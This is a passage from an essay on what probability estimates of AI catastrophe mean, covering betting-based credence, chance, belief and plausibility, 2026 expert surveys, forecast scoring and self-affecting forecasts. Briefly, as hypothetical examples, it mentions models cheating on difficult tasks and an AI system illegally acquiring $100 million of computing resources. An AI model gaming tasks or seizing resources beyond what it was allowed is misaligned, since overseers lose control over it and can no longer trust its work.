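The first reading doesn't require objective chances. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that probability exists only as a degree of belief, which he defined through betting. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if it rains tomorrow. If you would be equally happy to buy or sell it at £40, your credence in rain is 40%. On this view there is no true probability for the 40% to match, but other people can still show that a set of credences is incoherent. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance and dry weather an 80% chance would pay £110 in total for a ticket on each,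 but only one of them can pay out £100.

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win. A loan partly gets around this. If you think extinction within ten years has a 10% chance, and we ignore interest, £90 today is a fair price for your promise to pay £100 in ten years if humanity survives. But someone who expects the world to end may also want money sooner, so the price they accept is an imperfect guide to how likely they think extinction is.

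De Finetti also explained why people talk about unknown chances. Suppose you think the order of results in an endless series of coin tosses doesn't affect their probability, so that three heads followed by a tail is as probable as a tail followed by three heads. De Finetti proved that your credences then match those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads. The order of draws from Pólya's urn doesn't affect their probability either. AI catastrophe does not belong to a long series of similar events, so the theorem cannot give a meaning to "the unknown chance of AI catastrophe".

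### Two forecasters who both say 10%

David Lewis, unlike de Finetti, believed in objective chances. Lewis's Principal Principle connects them with belief. If you are certain that the chance of an event E is x, and you have no information about how things turned out, your credence in E should be x. If you are unsure what the chance is, your credence should be an average of the possible chances, weighted by how probable you think each one is:

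C(E) = x₁ × C(chance is x₁) + x₂ × C(chance is x₂) + …

Two people can therefore give the same figure for very different reasons. Suppose Ada is certain that the chance of AI catastrophe is 10%. Ben thinks there is a 10% probability that alignment is so hard that the chance of catastrophe is 99%, and a 90% probability that it is easy enough for the chance to be 0.1%. Ben's credence in catastrophe is 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 0.1%, which is also about 10%.

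Now engineers put a new alignment method through a demanding test. The method has a 90% chance of passing if alignment is easy and a 10% chance if alignment is hard. If it fails, Ben multiplies his prior probability for each case by the chance of failure in that case, which is 0.1 times 0.9 for hard and 0.9 times 0.1 for easy. Both products are 0.09, so the two cases are now equally probable.

| | Ada's estimate | Ben's estimate |
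|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 10% |
| If the method passes | 10% | 1.3% |
| If the method fails | 10% | 49.6% |

Ben has good reason to wait for the result before deciding whether to support a ban, but Ada does not. They would also disagree about repeated risks. Suppose ten companies each release a system that carries this risk, and the outcomes are independent once we know how hard alignment is. Ada should put the probability of at least one catastrophe at about 65%, and Ben at about 11%.

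Most people who disagree about AI sound more like Ben, since they argue about facts such as how hard it is to control what goals a system acquires. If determinism is true and there are no higher-level chances, the chance of catastrophe is already 0 or 1, and a 10% credence in catastrophe is a 10% credence that the chance is 1. The Principal Principle still works in that case, but it gives no guidance if AI catastrophe has no objective chance, not even 0. Then only de Finetti's reading is left.

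### Forecasts with a condition attached

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone built it without more robust alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes this alongside several people's overall estimates, but Christiano's claim is conditional. He could be nearly certain of it and still think catastrophe unlikely, if he expected alignment to improve in time. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that he did see a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon.

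Estimates of AI catastrophe are often conditional on present policies continuing. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance under present policies and a 2% chance under a strict treaty, and thinks there is a 50% chance of a treaty. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 6%. A listener who mistakes the 10% for the overall estimate will think the forecaster is more pessimistic than they are, and one who thinks the 6% assumes present policies will underestimate how risky the forecaster considers those policies.

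An overall estimate can also depend on unstated conditions. According to Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI ‘could kill us all’*, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but he called the current risk "low" and said he was worried about systems that improve themselves. If all the danger came from such systems, and they had a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, an overall risk of more than 10% would mean a risk of more than 20% if they did arrive.

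### A die with three hidden sides

Some people give a range. Hinton's latest estimate is 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. A single number may also stand for a range. Axios notes that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. This is confusing because someone who had studied the matter for years and settled on exactly 10% would also say "10%".

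A brief by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, suggests reporting the ignorance separately. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, which assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If you instead gave each hidden side a 1/2 chance of having a star, you would get 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2, or 5/12.

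CSET recommends two further measures, Belief and Plausibility, which need no assumption about the hidden sides. Belief is how far the evidence supports a star. Only one side definitely has one, so Belief is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides are definitely blank, so

Plausibility(star) = 1 − Belief(no star) = 1 − 2/6 = 4/6

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three hidden sides. If you turn one over and find a star, Belief rises to 2/6 and Plausibility stays at 4/6. If it is blank, Belief stays at 1/6 and Plausibility falls to 3/6. Once you have seen all six sides, Belief and Plausibility both equal the ordinary probability.

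Suppose one analyst thinks the evidence supports AI catastrophe to a degree of 5% and safety to a degree of 35%, with 60% left open. Belief in catastrophe is then 5% and Plausibility is 65%. Another analyst assigns 12% to catastrophe and 84% to safety, leaving 4% open, so Belief is 12% and Plausibility is 16%. If both ignored the open part, as in the answer of 1/3 for the die, they would both report a 12.5% probability of catastrophe. To show the difference, CSET wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against it.

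The method works better for the die than for AI. We know the die has six equally likely sides, so we can count the evidence in sixths. Nobody can count the evidence about AI this way, and the 5%, 35% and 60% are themselves judgments. The die also has a definite chance of landing on a star, which we could learn by looking at its hidden sides. An AI catastrophe may have no definite chance for us to learn, if some of the decisions involved have only imprecise chances or none.

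### The figures in 2026

Public interest in these numbers rose sharply in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his written claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no probability, but Hubinger gave his figure in a reply supporting him.

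The two statements also cover different periods. Hubinger meant the next ten years, but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which criticizes the figure as unscientific, restates it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 4.4%.

Other public estimates vary widely. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner also quotes Hinton as saying of estimates like his own that anybody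 who gives one "is really just making a wild guess".

Surveys give a better idea of what a group thinks, but the groups and the questions differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. This threshold is much lower than extinction, but it excludes a loss of human control in which few people die.

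The experts answered twice, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI kills more than 10% of people | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

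The Institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100.

The same survey included a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If both events are called "AI disasters", the probability of an AI disaster could accurately be reported as 62% or 1%, depending on which event is meant.

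In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 respondents who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Nine answers of 70% or more raised the mean above the median. Respondents interpreted disempowerment differently, and one put extinction itself below 10%. The organisers had invited leading people in AI safety and related fields, who probably would not have chosen this work if they thought the danger was tiny, so the survey does not show what AI researchers in general believe.

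AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses surveys of researchers who publish at major AI conferences. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5% under most wordings of the question and 10% under one. A 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower medians for extinction from AI by 2100, at 3% for experts in the relevant fields and 0.38% for superforecasters. Individual answers differed far more than the medians, with the middle 90% ranging from about one in a million to 37%, even excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero.

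The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts that the university conducted with researchers at MIT. Scribner reports that, if business continues as usual, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from cyberattacks and weapons. The Institute's experts gave at most 1% for 2030. The estimates probably differ because the survey's "catastrophic harm" includes events much smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity, though the two groups may actually disagree by a factor of twenty.

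O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking for probabilities hides both uncertainty and the diversity of people's views. They instead asked an open question about what worried researchers most. Only 3% named an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This doesn't contradict the median of 5% from 2023, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

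Researchers can rank catastrophe low among their worries and still want AI development to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey from November in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People with very different estimates of the risk could share that policy preference.

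### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record cannot show whether a forecaster overestimates rare events. If so, this weakens one possible reason to trust an estimate of AI catastrophe, which is that forecasters who were right about other things agree on it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, when the true chance of each is 0.01%. The probability that none of them happens is 99%. If the true chance of each were 1%, that probability would still be 37%, so the absence of disasters is only weak evidence that the forecaster exaggerated.

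The Brier score, the usual method for scoring forecasts, barely penalizes people for exaggerating rare dangers. It squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 1% to a disaster that never happens loses 0.0001 points, while one who gives 60% to an election result that does happen loses 0.16, or 1,600 times as much. Someone could therefore exaggerate every rare danger a hundredfold and still win a tournament by forecasting elections well.

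Underestimates of rare events are easier to expose than overestimates, because a single disaster can discredit a forecaster who put its probability at one in a million. But this doesn't help with extinction, since nobody would be left to check the forecast.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, because the results come in within a few years. These results don't directly show how likely catastrophe is, but they can change the overall risk implied by the Institute's conditional estimates. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress can only be slow or rapid. An expert who accepts the medians for 2100 (2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid) and gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If AI then improves faster than the expert expected, and the expert raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the overall risk rises to 6.8%, even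 though neither the 2% nor the 10% has been tested.

Estimates of AI catastrophe change with the definition of the event, the deadline, the wording of the question and who is asked, and they should also change with evidence about the speed of progress. They can track the danger itself only if some available evidence can distinguish a dangerous future from a safe one.

### Evidence that both sides expected

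The forum post that introduced the idea of a "canonical" probability argues that present evidence mostly can't do this. It relies on Bayes' rule, which describes how a reasonable person should respond to evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

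The post compares a worldview to a programming language, in which some ideas take less code to express than others. People usually give simpler theories a higher starting probability, but which theories are simple depends on the language. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Yudkowsky replied with a parable that likens superintelligence to an approaching asteroid. Catastrophe is easy to describe in a worldview built around misaligned goals, but a safe outcome may be simpler to describe in one built around medical risks and institutions.

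Suppose one kind of theory implies an 80% chance of catastrophe and another kind implies 2%. Someone who gives the first kind 90% of the weight will estimate the overall probability at 72.2%, and someone who gives it 10% will estimate 9.8%. Neither kind predicts that a catastrophe would have happened by now, so another year without one leaves both estimates nearly unchanged.

New evidence may push the two sides further apart. If a model finds hundreds of security holes in common software, one person may see a system that could break out of human control, while another may see a tool for fixing the holes before they can be exploited. The gap between their estimates would then grow at times and narrow at others instead of shrinking steadily.

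A commenter imagined a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see an object the size of the Moon heading straight for them. It would be absurd for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable, because they can use physics to predict what will happen. The commenter thinks the case of AI is similar. People who argue about AI catastrophe appeal to algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and there is plenty of evidence about all of these. A reasoner with unlimited patience could settle the argument, perhaps by simulating a million civilizations as each built superintelligence.

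The post's author replied that the meteor is unprecedented but nobody disputes its mechanism, so new measurements bring everyone's estimates together. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. Even a large amount of evidence can't settle that disagreement if both sides expected all of it. And even with unlimited computing power, the reasoner would not know which simulation to run. It would have to consider every set of rules that fits what we have seen so far, and those rules lead to different predictions.

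This is a good answer to the simulation argument, but it doesn't establish that both sides expect the same evidence. Suppose the alarming theories give an 80% probability to some finding, for example that a new generation of models cheats more often on difficult tasks, and the reassuring theories give it 30%. Each finding like this multiplies the odds in favour of the alarming theories by 8/3. Five independent ones would turn odds of 9 to 1 against those theories into odds of about 15 to 1 in their favour. Defenders of the reassuring theories could adjust them afterwards to fit each finding, as the author expects, but Bayes' rule uses the probabilities a theory gave before anyone knew the result.

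This depends on people stating those probabilities in advance, and the author recommends something close to that. He or she proposes that rival camps agree on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on whether it would raise or lower their estimates. Few people have made such agreements, so for now the author is largely right that the estimates reflect the worldviews people started with.

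Scientific institutions are slow to settle disagreements of this sort. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence so that people with different starting beliefs can accept the verdict. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. Cotra worries about existential risk from AI and disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about its size, but has some sympathy with their reluctance to base policy on speculative probabilities. But if an AI catastrophe could happen within ten years, governments cannot wait eighty years for a consensus.

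### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast of AI catastrophe may persuade people to prevent one, whereas an astronomer's forecast has no effect on an asteroid. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that by 12 September the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown and OpenAI had delayed its plan to sell shares to the public.

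The timing does not prove the warnings caused this. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. There had also been a series of alarming incidents. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin thinks competition between the companies may prevent a slowdown anyway.

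A forecaster who expects to influence people has to allow for their reaction. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act. Suppose also that the probability that they act is twice the published forecast, f, for any forecast up to 50%. The risk after publication is then

30% − 25% × 2f = 30% − 0.5f

If the forecaster publishes 30%, the risk falls to 15% and the forecast is too high. If the forecaster publishes 15%, the risk is 22.5% and the forecast is too low. Only a forecast of 20% is correct once published, because the resulting risk is also 20%. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists under fairly general conditions, as long as the reaction to it has no sudden jumps.

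If the risk changes abruptly once a forecast passes some threshold, there may be no correct forecast to publish. For example, if governments act only when the published forecast is above 10%, and acting lowers the risk from 30% to 5%, then any forecast above 10% makes the risk 5% and any other forecast leaves it at 30%. Every published forecast would therefore be wrong. The risk still has a definite value after each possible announcement, and someone who kept their own estimate private could know it.

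A conditional forecast, such as "30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act", avoids the problem because it remains correct however governments respond. It is also harder to discredit. If an unconditional warning leads to a treaty and no catastrophe follows, critics will say that the forecaster was wrong, and nobody can rerun history without the warning to check.

Warnings could also increase the danger. A government that hears how powerful AI may become could decide to build it before its rivals do. Forecasters disagree about how people will react to smaller shocks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, some participants expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety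 grounds by 2030.

### Decisions without a true probability

A government has to decide whether to restrict AI even if no estimate of the risk is the true one. Suppose a restriction would cost 1% as much as a catastrophe and would halve its probability. The restriction is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe without it is above 2%. If every reasonable estimate lies between 5% and 50%, the government should impose the restriction, even though nobody can say which estimate is best. If reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 50%, the answer depends on which one the government uses.

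In that second case, the government could act on the highest reasonable estimate, but then whoever has the most frightening theory would decide policy. If it acted on the lowest, the most complacent would decide. It could also average the estimates, but it would have no evidence for how to weight them. None of these rules is neutral, so officials would do better to say which one they are using than to present the result as a measurement.

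People can agree that the risk of AI catastrophe has reached their limit even if they disagree about the probability and the limit. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey on AI and national security in which 61% of respondents thought the probability of catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. One person in that group might have estimated the probability at 2% and another at 20%, as long as each had a threshold no higher than their estimate.

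For some decisions, the size of a change in risk matters more than the starting risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who agreed to advise a new institute that wants to use mathematics to make AI safer, gives an argument for its work in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, since 0.1% of the world's population is about that many people. The calculation is the same whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%.

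The 0.1 still needs justification. If AI catastrophe has no objective probability, the figure describes a change in credence, and someone with slightly different but reasonable beliefs might put it at 0.01 or 1. It helps show how much a small reduction would be worth, but it is poor evidence that the institute will achieve one.

Competition complicates the choice further. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to analyse whether to let AI systems start designing their own successors when another party faces the same choice, and argues that we lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is zero if neither of two companies starts, 10% if one does and 12% if both do. A company that expects its rival to hold back would add ten percentage points to the risk by starting. If it expects the rival to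 start anyway, it would add only two, and might decide that the profits were worth it. Both companies could reason this way and produce a 12% risk that neither would have accepted alone. Even if they agreed on all three probabilities, they could still need a treaty to avoid that outcome.
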